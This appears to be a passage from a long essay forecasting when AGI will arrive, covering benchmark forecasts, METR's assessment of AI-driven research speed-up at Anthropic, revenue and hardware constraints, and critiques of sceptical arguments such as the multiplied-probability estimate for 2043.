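|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (Todd's own forecast) | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd's own forecast) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

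Todd thinks he made two mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he set his forecasts halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. The faster trend continued. He also read percentage scores too literally. Early on, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so progress can be rapid while scores are still low. Progress has not outpaced every forecast. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high, and events have moved at only 70 to 90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*.

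The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions, in about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians could take years to confirm it, and by October AI had produced solutions to hundreds of other open problems. Todd had expected a larger gap between answering test questions and finding something new, but in mathematics the gap was small, and high scores on FrontierMath were an early sign of real results. Naam's data may differ because much of a researcher's day consists of unclear requests and unreliable tools, whereas a proof is either correct or incorrect and other people can check it.

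Todd's results appear to contradict those of Brooks, who has found his own dated predictions slightly too optimistic, but the two score different things. Brooks mostly asks when a machine will do a job in the world, such as carrying passengers without a driver, while most of Todd's list consists of test scores and sales. The sales are important evidence because customers pay for work they find useful, not for benchmark results, but they don't measure how much of a person's job a system can take over.

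Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. The commentator Richard Hanania finds it puzzling that people who said AI would improve very fast have been right, while the growth and job losses that were supposed to follow have not appeared. One explanation is that firms are slow to reorganise, in which case AI is on schedule but its effects will arrive late. Another is that AI's remaining weaknesses, such as agents' failures on some short tasks at OpenAI, prevent firms from handing over whole jobs. Rising scores are compatible with both explanations, so although forecasters can extend the curves to predict next year's scores with some confidence, they need evidence from workplaces to tell how close those scores are to AGI.

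## AI as a tool for building AI

The date of AGI depends most on how useful AI is in AI laboratories. Developers use their current models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. They also sell those models and spend the income on more computing power. Developers of the hardware goals had neither kind of help. An artificial heart that keeps a patient alive for 100 days is no use in designing one that lasts ten years, and an unfinished Mars rocket brings in no income.

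AI may therefore have two feedback loops, one through research and one through revenue. Either could keep going or run down.

### The research loop

The research loop has four steps.

1. A developer trains a model and gives it to its own researchers.
2. The researchers get more done, because the model writes code, runs experiments and sorts the results.
3. They find better training methods sooner, so the next model arrives earlier or is more capable.
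4. That model takes over more of the work, and the cycle repeats.

People in the field call the extreme form of this recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without human help.

The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research weakens if good ideas become harder to find faster than AI makes researchers more productive. Chip makers have had a similar loop for decades, because engineers use computers to design the chips for the next computers. It never led to runaway progress. Chip density doubled at a steady pace, and the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping this up took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

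A simple model shows where the dividing line falls. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that each doubling of the total research done so far brings r doublings in the efficiency of AI software. Twice the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last, and progress speeds up until something else stops it. If r is 0.7, each takes about 1.35 times as long, and the loop fades. The dividing line is r = 1. If experiments also need computing power, which matters as much as research labour and stays fixed, the exponent becomes 1/r − 1/2 and the dividing line rises to r = 2. Nobody has measured r reliably for language models.

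No laboratory has reached the stage that this model describes. People still choose the experiments and judge the results, and these steps limit the gains from faster coding. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, the researcher can at most double their output unless they also change how they work.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put the figure into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with his conclusion. A commenter on Kwa's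 post argued that writing code faster lets a team test more ideas, but that it finds good ones only about as often as before.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Measuring the loop properly requires data that AI companies keep private. Anthropic gave METR access to some of it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. A small team studied staff surveys, training compute records and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the team neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

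The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The online guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that this version draws mostly on the company's internal benchmarks, so it is not directly comparable with the public one. The method fits one straight line to the scores before October 2025 and another to the scores since, then divides the second slope by the first. The result was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which means Anthropic had made about two years of progress, at its old pace, in one year.

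Other versions of the calculation gave different answers.

| Estimate | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, including unreleased models | 1.9 (interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| Different assumptions about how task difficulty varies | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from other laboratories included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

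The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about task difficulty. METR found that most alternative assumptions about difficulty fit the data about equally well.

The figure of 1.4, which Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports, matters more for the date of AGI. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the speed-up is one company catching up with its rivals, which brings AGI no closer. The public Epoch index has hardly sped up, since its best score rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, against 14 for the whole period since late 2024. However, the public index leaves out models that companies use internally. Anthropic finished training three such models between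 July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR based its overall judgement on more than the index, and the team was not unanimous. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to check. As the previous section described, AI agents have done much worse at choosing research directions and designing useful tests. A laboratory could double its pace on well-specified tasks while gaining little in these other areas.

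### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that Anthropic's training compute had not started growing faster, which ruled out the simplest explanation for the acceleration. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain how long it has lasted.

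METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. The estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a number. METR also thought that other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Employees told METR that AI mainly assists them and does not yet work on its own, though they saw early signs of that changing. One said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, with good reason. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when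 it had slowed them by 19%. The tools are much better now, but people may still misjudge how much AI helps.

A METR survey from May 2026 gave much lower figures. Participants reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times and their speed by 3 times. METR (2026) expects speed gains to overstate gains in value and gives reasons to doubt the size of both.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks, from the roughly 100-page report the team submitted. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR does not accept payment from AI companies, but they give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown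 calls, research group says*.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

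Anthropic's official position had been more cautious. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress, and its public risk report in August estimated a smaller gain. The private version expressed less certainty, and METR calculated from one of the indicators in it that the pace had already risen 1.97-fold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

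*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. The company based this claim on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had placed that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. However, Anthropic's forecast that the loop will strengthen is not evidence that it already has.

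### Whether the faster pace can last

Doubling the overall pace requires a much larger gain in research labour, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

AI progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. If algorithms supplied two thirds, they need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, since some of the speed-up may have other causes.

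Better algorithms in turn depend on researchers and on computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour times compute. Labour must then become four to nine times as productive for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the productivity gain Anthropic needs today at about tenfold. Each researcher would then do ten days' work in a day, including reading, thinking and meetings.

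Her result is close to the 12-fold gain in the staff polls, but agreement between a rough model and a loose poll is fairly weak evidence for either. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged even a fourfold gain of this kind very unlikely. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Either those expectations were far too low, or much of METR's doubling came from something other than AI.

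Cotra's model also implies that AI must keep becoming more useful just to maintain the new pace, since ideas get harder to find and Anthropic cannot hire people much faster than before. If AI's help keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. A chart with a single bend in October 2025 is consistent with both a lasting new pace and the start of runaway acceleration.

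A third possibility is that the jump was temporary. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Claude Mythos Preview scored so well because it was unusually large, and that progress would slow once compute returned to its trend. METR's findings are evidence against this, since METR ruled out faster growth in compute and the later internal models made a lasting change look more likely. The essay's other suggestion, that Anthropic may optimise its models for its own benchmarks, is harder to dismiss, and such optimisation would inflate an index built mostly from those benchmarks.

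A developer can also weaken the loop on purpose. In late November, Anthropic said that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. The three internal models finished training roughly five or six weeks apart, so the wait could take up about a third of each interval. It slows research less than that fraction suggests, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check whether it follows the rule, and that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt as safety research.

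### The revenue loop and public budgets

The second loop depends on customers. A developer sells access to a model, spends the proceeds on chips and staff, trains a better model and sells it to more people. Investors speed this up by providing money in advance. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first months of 2026. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so overall growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the revenue rose.

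The loop pays for itself only if sales grow at least as fast as the cost of the next model. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, much more slowly than sales have grown recently. But developers also pay for experiments, staff and the chips that serve customers, and they still rely heavily on investors. Todd notes that competition from open-source models tends to hold prices below what AI is worth to its users.

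OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualized revenue of $100 billion in July 2026. Two more years of eightfold annual growth would bring it to $6.4 trillion, about a fifth of the American economy. Revenue growth will therefore slow within a year or two unless AI takes over a large share of the work people now do, which would come close to AGI.

Even so, AI has far more funding than the Mars mission ever had. NASA's budget is around $25 billion a year, a quarter of what customers pay those two companies. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft now spend more in one year on capital projects, mainly data centres, than the whole Apollo programme cost (about $260 billion in 2020 dollars).

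AI companies can fund research by selling their current models, because customers pay for what those models do now and need not care about AGI. Taxpayers get very little from a half-finished Mars programme. Artificial hearts have an intermediate use as a bridge to transplant, but surgeons implant too few of them to pay for much research. Hardware can sometimes fund further development too, as SpaceX found a large market for its intermediate product, the Falcon 9.

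Private money can also disappear faster than public money. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and shareholders can sell them in an afternoon. AI has lost its backers before, in the 1970s and again around 1990, when results fell short of what researchers had promised.

In Cotra's model, progress would slow but not stop if investment fell so far that training compute stopped growing. With algorithms improving three times as fast as before, progress would at first fall from twice the old pace to about one and a half times. It would then slow further, because researchers would have no additional computing power for experiments while ideas kept getting harder to find. If AI has contributed less than METR thinks, the drop would be larger.

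The data centres would survive a crash. After the telecoms crash of 2001, bankrupt companies' fibre-optic cables stayed in the ground, and new owners bought them cheaply and used them. Chips become obsolete faster than cables, but a crash would probably delay AGI by years, not decades, unless investors withheld funding for as long as governments have put off sending people to Mars.

### Delays that AI can shorten

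As long as customers find each new model worth buying, the revenue loop frees AI development from the main cause of the Mars mission's delay, dependence on governments that keep changing their minds. The research loop only shortens delays, and it does much less about time spent waiting than about a shortage of research labour.

If a share w of the remaining time goes on waiting, and AI makes the rest of the work s times as fast, the time needed falls to

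w + (1 − w)/s

of what it was. Suppose that five of the seven years between an artificial heart's first patient and its approval go on following patients. Even if AI made all the other work ten times as fast, the process would still take 5.2 years.

AI research involves less waiting than that, but large training runs and tests of long projects still take months. As AI speeds up coding and routine experiments, waiting and the judgement at which AI is weakest make up a growing share of the remaining work. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it was not confident in its conclusion.

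## Physical barriers, known and unknown

METR found that no bottleneck would halt Anthropic over the next year. A similar but much broader claim is that nobody knows of a physical barrier to AGI. This is probably true, but its usefulness for forecasting depends on the kind of obstacle that might lie ahead.

- A known hard barrier is a physical limit or unsolved physical problem that blocks a goal until somebody overcomes it. Clotting has been one for the permanent artificial heart.
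- A soft limit makes each further step slower or more expensive. Supersonic drag did this to Concorde through its fuel bill.
- An unnoticed barrier also blocks the goal, but nobody has come far enough to run into it.

### What "no hard barrier" rules out

No law of physics forbids a machine that does the full range of human cognitive work, since the human brain does it on about 20 watts. But artificial hearts and fusion power also had working examples in nature. A natural heart can pump for eighty years without clotting, and the Sun has fused hydrogen for billions of years, but engineers cannot copy the heart's living, self-renewing lining or the Sun's gravity. Similarly, the brain shows that AGI is possible, but not that computer chips and today's training methods can produce it.

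AGI faces no known hard physical barrier, but soft limits such as cost could still stop it. Supersonic passenger flight had no hard barrier either, and Concorde carried passengers for 27 years before it ended, mostly because of cost. Anyone who argues from the absence of a hard barrier also has to show that AI will stay cheap enough for people to keep paying for it.

For unnoticed barriers, the value of the claim depends on how hard people have looked. Let u be the chance, before anyone looks, that such a barrier exists, and let d be the chance that researchers would have found it by now if it did. If they have found nothing, the chance that it exists is

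u(1 − d) / (1 − ud).

Suppose that u is 50%. If researchers would very likely have found the barrier by now (d = 90%), the chance falls to 9%. If they would probably have missed it (d = 10%), the chance is still 47%.

The early history of the artificial heart shows how hard it is to judge d from the inside. Researchers knew about clotting before the American programme began in 1964. In 1963, the surgeon Vincent Gott and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had bonded heparin, an anti-clotting drug, to a graphite surface to keep blood from clotting on it. In 1973, official attention was on the power supply. *The Totally Implantable Artificial Heart*, published that year by a panel of the US National Heart and Lung Institute, dealt at length with the radiation that a plutonium-powered heart would give off. The panel's job was to consider the social effects of a working heart, not to rank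 engineering problems, but it does not seem to have expected blood to be the main obstacle fifty years later.

The early researchers identified clotting as a problem but badly underestimated it. They could not have known why it would be so hard to treat. Scientists did not isolate the enzyme that cuts von Willebrand factor until the 1990s, and doctors did not link the loss of the factor's long chains to bleeding in patients with assist devices until around 2008.

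For AI, d differs from one ability to another. Hundreds of millions of people use language models, so they notice a weakness that affects short tasks within days. Very few people have tried to have an AI run a project for a year, so a weakness that only matters in projects that long could easily have gone unnoticed.

### The comparison with fusion

Logan Zoellner's 2021 post *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion* argues that knowing exactly what stands in the way of a technology is a sign that it is close, so the absence of a known barrier counts against AGI being near. Zoellner asks readers to compare two unnamed technologies. For the first, scientists fully understand the physical laws, agree that an existing blueprint will work, and have tens of billions of dollars to build it. For the second, nobody agrees on the underlying rules, most experts think the existing blueprints will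 fail at any scale, and the largest projects cost tens of millions of dollars, which people often call too expensive. Most readers would bet on the first, which is fusion.

The premise about money was doubtful in 2021 and is now wrong. One reader replied at the time that the cost of the ITER tokamak should be compared with what all AI researchers spent on chips while it was being built, not with the cost of training one model. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the largest technology companies made more than $400 billion in capital investments in 2025 and will probably spend 75% more in 2026. ITER will cost tens of billions in total.

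The premise about blueprints still partly holds. Given how much scores in mathematics and programming have risen, few people would now claim a consensus that scaling can't take language models much further. But developers have added reinforcement learning, long chains of reasoning and tools since 2021, so the success of today's models does not show that scaling up the 2021 design would have been enough. Experts also disagree about what comes next. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in a 2022 position paper that human-level AI needs a different kind of system, one that learns to predict how the world changes.

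Zoellner's premise about physics still holds completely. Scaling laws describe how well a model will predict text, but not which abilities it will have. As one reader of the post pointed out, good theory lets fusion researchers rule out a reactor design before anyone builds it. AI researchers usually have to train a model to find out what it can do.

Theory is a poor guide to dates, though. Another reader brought up the Breitspurbahn, a railway with tracks three metres apart that Hitler planned to connect Europe's cities. It needed no dramatic new technology, but nobody ever built it. ITER has also been delayed. Zoellner gave fusion less than an even chance of "positive energy" by 2035, ITER's target at the time, and he was right about ITER, which now plans its first experiments with deuterium and tritium for 2039. The National Ignition Facility's laser shot of December 2022 achieved positive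 energy only if the energy drawn from the grid isn't counted.

In a further reply, the commenter wrote that fusion itself is easy and has existed in bombs for some 70 years, but that controlled fusion is hard. The commenter argued that AGI would be more like the bomb, because it would keep itself going once somebody achieved it. This argument works if AGI only has to exist, but an AGI that a company could sell would have to behave as its developer intends, which makes it more like the reactor. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the difference between building a system and controlling it already matters.

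Since 2021, AI has advanced much faster than fusion, mostly in funding and methods, the two areas where Zoellner thought it was weakest. His remaining argument is that we have no theory for estimating how far away AGI is. This justifies wide uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, but not the conclusion that it will arrive after fusion.

### Chips and memory

AI is software that runs on a great deal of hardware, and in 2026 most of that hardware is hard to get.

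Chips are probably not the worst problem. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion in one quarter, and Energy News Beat's *The AI Boom Didn't Run Out of Demand* notes that the company sees securing land, power and buildings as the next critical phase. Nvidia may have an interest in blaming other parts of the supply chain, but the IEA's figures support its view. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), an account of the agency's *World Energy Outlook*, reports that the world's stock of servers with AI chips has grown 18-fold since 2020. The bottleneck in making the chips is advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory closely enough to work as one unit.

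Memory is scarcer. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked DRAM, the working memory in every computer. Three companies make about 90% of the world's DRAM, and AI data centres will take roughly 70% of the supply this year, according to projections in Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar* reports that the contract price of a standard 16-gigabit chip rose from about $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. TuttoTech's *La carenza di memorie DRAM peggiorerà secondo Micron* (2026) reports that Micron, one of the three makers, has already sold 75% of its 2027 output and that, according to a Micron executive, buyers get only about half of the memory they ask for. The true shortfall may be smaller, because buyers who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need.

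Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by years. The IEA expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. The head of TeamGroup, a Taiwanese memory company, sees no balance before the second half of 2028. SK Hynix, one of the three big memory makers, warned in October that the shortage could persist through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Memory makers benefit when customers expect a long shortage, because it encourages them to sign long contracts, and SK Hynix has such contracts for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. Its share price had nevertheless halved since the middle of the year, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow.

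The memory shortage hurts AI developers less than it hurts other buyers. AI developers can pay more than the makers of phones and game consoles, and memory companies have moved production towards them because the margins are higher. More supply is also coming from SK Hynix, which is raising its spending on capacity from about $23 billion in 2025 to at least $30 billion in 2026.

### Power and buildings

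Arshad (2026), in *A 'mismatch in timing'*, reports a finding by the insurance broker Howden that the power demand of American data centres is growing by 19% a year and the grid by 2%. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* claims, based on these growth rates, that demand exceeds supply tenfold. This cannot be right, since by the same account data centres used only 5% of grid capacity in 2025. Their share has still grown from 0.1% in 2000, and will reach about 11% in 2030 if both rates continue.

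TechRadar also makes the strongest claim that power will stop AI, citing a Gartner report that growing demand could halt the construction of new data centres by 2030. The IEA instead expects a delay. In its central forecast, data centres' electricity use rises from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. It considers faster growth less likely before 2030 because of shortages, but possible afterwards, once manufacturers have added capacity.

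The delays are long because the equipment takes years to arrive. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the agency's work, gives lead times of two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. New transmission lines can take several times as long as the wind and solar farms they connect (Tom's Hardware, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). Many developers therefore want to burn gas on site. A June IEA presentation, *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), puts such projects for American data centres at 47 gigawatts (GW). The newsletter puts proposals at 70 GW, with only 5.6 GW under construction. An on-site plant also has to be 30 to 70% larger than the load it serves to be reliable, and it needs the same scarce turbines.

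Data centers are running late too. In July, Patrizio (2026) warned in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that up to half of the capacity planned for the year could slip. Martucci (2026) found in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that shortages of skilled workers and equipment, along with local opposition, threaten even projects backed by big technology companies. In *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), the research firm Rystad Energy expects companies to complete 121 GW of the 300 GW of American capacity they have announced for 2027 to 2030. Slow construction pushes nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027–28 past the planned year. A renewed pause on permits in Texas would delay only about 3 GW, or more than 10 GW if pauses lasted a further year.

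Forecasters disagree even on the size of the boom. Rystad's 121 GW for the United States alone is about what the IEA expects the whole world to add by 2030, although the two may define capacity differently.

### Slower or stopped

A rough calculation suggests that these limits could slow AI progress. The IEA expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, which is about 25% growth a year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that leading AI chips do about 40% more calculation per unit of energy each year. At those rates, total computing power would grow about 75% a year. Epoch also found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. A developer can sustain that pace for a while by giving one run a larger share of its chips, but once a run uses most of them, it can grow only as fast as the developer's total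 computing power.

In Cotra's model of AI progress, where growth in training compute supplied half of the old pace, this would cut compute's contribution to a little over a third of its former size. Progress at twice the old pace would slow to about 1.7 times the old pace, and somewhat further because researchers would also have less computing power for experiments than they had expected. Even if construction stopped, developers could put newer chips into their existing buildings.

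Each of these inputs would slow AI, but none would stop it by itself. They would stop it if, as with Concorde, the cost of each step rose beyond what customers would pay. So far, AI's costs have fallen. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, though the long tasks that people now give to AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query.

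### Ten steps to AGI by 2043

Some sceptics accept that no single obstacle would stop AGI but argue that the obstacles together will. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made this argument in *Transformative AGI by 2043 Is Less Than 1% Likely*. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They set a high bar, close to the wide reading of AGI: AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. They listed ten things that must happen by 2043, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the estimates.

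| Step | Their estimate | Running product | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% | 60% | More likely |
| AGI that learns faster than people | 40% | 24% | Open |
| Running cost under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | Much more likely |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% | Little changed |
| Huge growth in chips and power | 46% | 1.1% | More likely, though building is late |
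| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% | Little changed |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% | Less likely, after OpenAI's pauses |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% | No better |
| No derailment by a pandemic | 90% | 0.42% | Little changed |
| No derailment by a depression | 95% | 0.40% | Little changed |

The running cost lowers the probability more than any other step. Without it, the answer would be 2.5% instead of 0.4%. The low figure comes from an estimate of how much computing the brain does. One critic read the paper as assuming that each firing of a synapse, a connection between brain cells, takes 1 million to 10 million arithmetic operations to imitate. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. On that assumption, if each fired once a second, imitating the brain would take at least 100,000 of today's leading chips, which nobody could rent for $25 an hour.

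The critic replied that, by this measure, GPT-3 should have behaved like a brain with about a thousand neurons, far fewer than a fruit fly has. Since then, AI has supported his argument by solving open problems in mathematics on far less hardware than the estimate would require for a human brain. Nobody has yet shown an AI doing a whole job at $25 an hour, but a 16% chance by 2043 now looks much too low.

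Other readers objected to multiplying the probabilities. Separately estimated probabilities can be multiplied only if the events are independent, and several of these are not, since cheap AI and a huge supply of chips tend to arrive together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that the events are linked but replied that they had allowed for this. Their 46% for chips and power is the probability if the earlier steps succeed, and their estimate without that condition would be much lower.

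This answers the simple form of the objection, but the fifth step is still hard to estimate in practice. A forecaster has to imagine a world that already has the algorithms, the fast learning, the cheap running costs and the robots, and judge how eagerly companies would build chips there. A forecaster can easily picture today's world instead and put the number too low. If the first step stays at 60% and the next four each have an 80% chance once the earlier ones are in place, the chance of completing all five is 25%, not 1.1%. The paper's own figures for the five derailments then bring the total to about 9%.

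The method also treats a shortfall in one place as final, although a gain elsewhere could make up for it. Very efficient algorithms, for example, would need fewer chips. The critic compared the method to estimating the chance that five random quantities add up to more than their average total by requiring each one to be above average. This gives one in 32, but the actual chance is one half.

Another critic pointed out that the paper includes surprises that would delay AGI but none that would speed it up. He suggested an international race, an expensive early AGI that makes the missing discoveries itself, and a boom in investment, which has since happened. If each had a 5% chance of putting AGI back on schedule, the total would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. With a 1% chance each, it would be about 3%. The authors called it very reasonable to include such cases.

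Christiano thought the main disagreement was about whether AI would automate research and development, which he expected to shorten the timeline radically. None of the ten steps covers such automation. METR's findings at Anthropic are some evidence for his view, though they concern well-specified tasks at only one company.

The calculation is more useful as a list of requirements than as a forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were right that AGI in the wide sense needs several things at once, and one of them, robots, is still missing. AGI in the narrow sense doesn't need robots, and its running cost matters less because even an expensive AGI would count.

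### Abilities that AI may lack

A hard barrier to AGI need not be physical. Sceptics name several abilities that people have and AI systems lack, which they regard as research problems that more computing power will not solve. If they are right about any of these, the lack of that ability is an obstacle to AGI as clotting is to the artificial heart. Such a barrier should show up as an ability that does not improve while others do.

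Continual learning means learning on the job. A language model's weights are fixed after training, so unlike a new employee, a model that works for a firm for a year gains no lasting skill from it. Retraining it on each day's work would be expensive and could damage its other abilities. There are signs that this matters, because specialists are much faster than skilled newcomers at some of METR's tasks, and an AI model starts every task as a newcomer. Developers give models written notes and longer working memories, which help. Better memory management lifted GPT-6 Astra to a near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, whose rules a player has to discover. Hardly anyone has tested whether notes can replace a year's experience, so the answer is unknown.

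Data efficiency is how much a learner gets from each example. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, while a child hears roughly 100 million words by age twelve. AlphaStar, a program that DeepMind built to play the strategy game *StarCraft II*, first studied 971,000 human games, about 18 years of continuous play at ten minutes a game. The gap matters less than its size suggests, because a developer trains a model once and then copies it. Models can also pick up a new rule from a handful of examples within a single prompt. The original ARC-AGI test, which the best models have almost mastered, measures this ability. The gap should matter most where examples are few, as with projects that take years.

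Learning from video is harder than learning from text. Text comes in meaningful units, and a model can assign a probability to each likely next word. It can't usefully do that for every pixel of the next video frame, because there are too many possible frames. Some sceptics have concluded that AI cannot learn from video in anything like the way it learns from text. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta released in 2025, is evidence against the strong form of this claim. The group trained it on over a million hours of video to predict a summary of what happens next, rather than the pixels. After a further 62 hours of robot video, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories it had not seen. However, Motamed and colleagues found in early 2025 that realistic video generators had a very poor grasp of physics, and that the most realistic ones were not the best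 at it. This may not matter much under the narrow reading of AGI, since work done through a computer mostly needs a system that can read a screen.

Physical skill matters only under the wide reading of AGI, where it is the strongest candidate for a hard barrier. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar machine within tens of hours, but robots have no equivalent of the internet's text to learn from, because nobody has recorded what billions of hours of gripping, twisting and lifting feel like. Optimists answer that thousands of copies of a robot can practise at once and share what they learn. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it still made many mistakes. Even a robot that succeeds nine times out of ten may break something when it fails, which a mathematics model would not.

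## Rare failures and the long tail

Engineers measure reliability in nines. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, and each tenfold cut in the failure rate adds another, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Even if no missing ability proves to be a hard barrier, AI could still fail too often, and in too many different ways, for anyone to trust it with a whole job. This possibility is often the main argument of sceptics who accept that AGI is software, needs no certificate and faces no known physical barrier.

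### What the long-tail reply claims

Second Thoughts made the point with a car that has to keep its lane before it can meet windblown rubbish. Put exactly, the reply makes three claims:

- The remaining problems are of many kinds.
- Each kind is rare, though together they come up often enough to matter.
- Developers cannot see most of them until they have solved the common ones, either because the system fails before it reaches them or because too few cases have come up.

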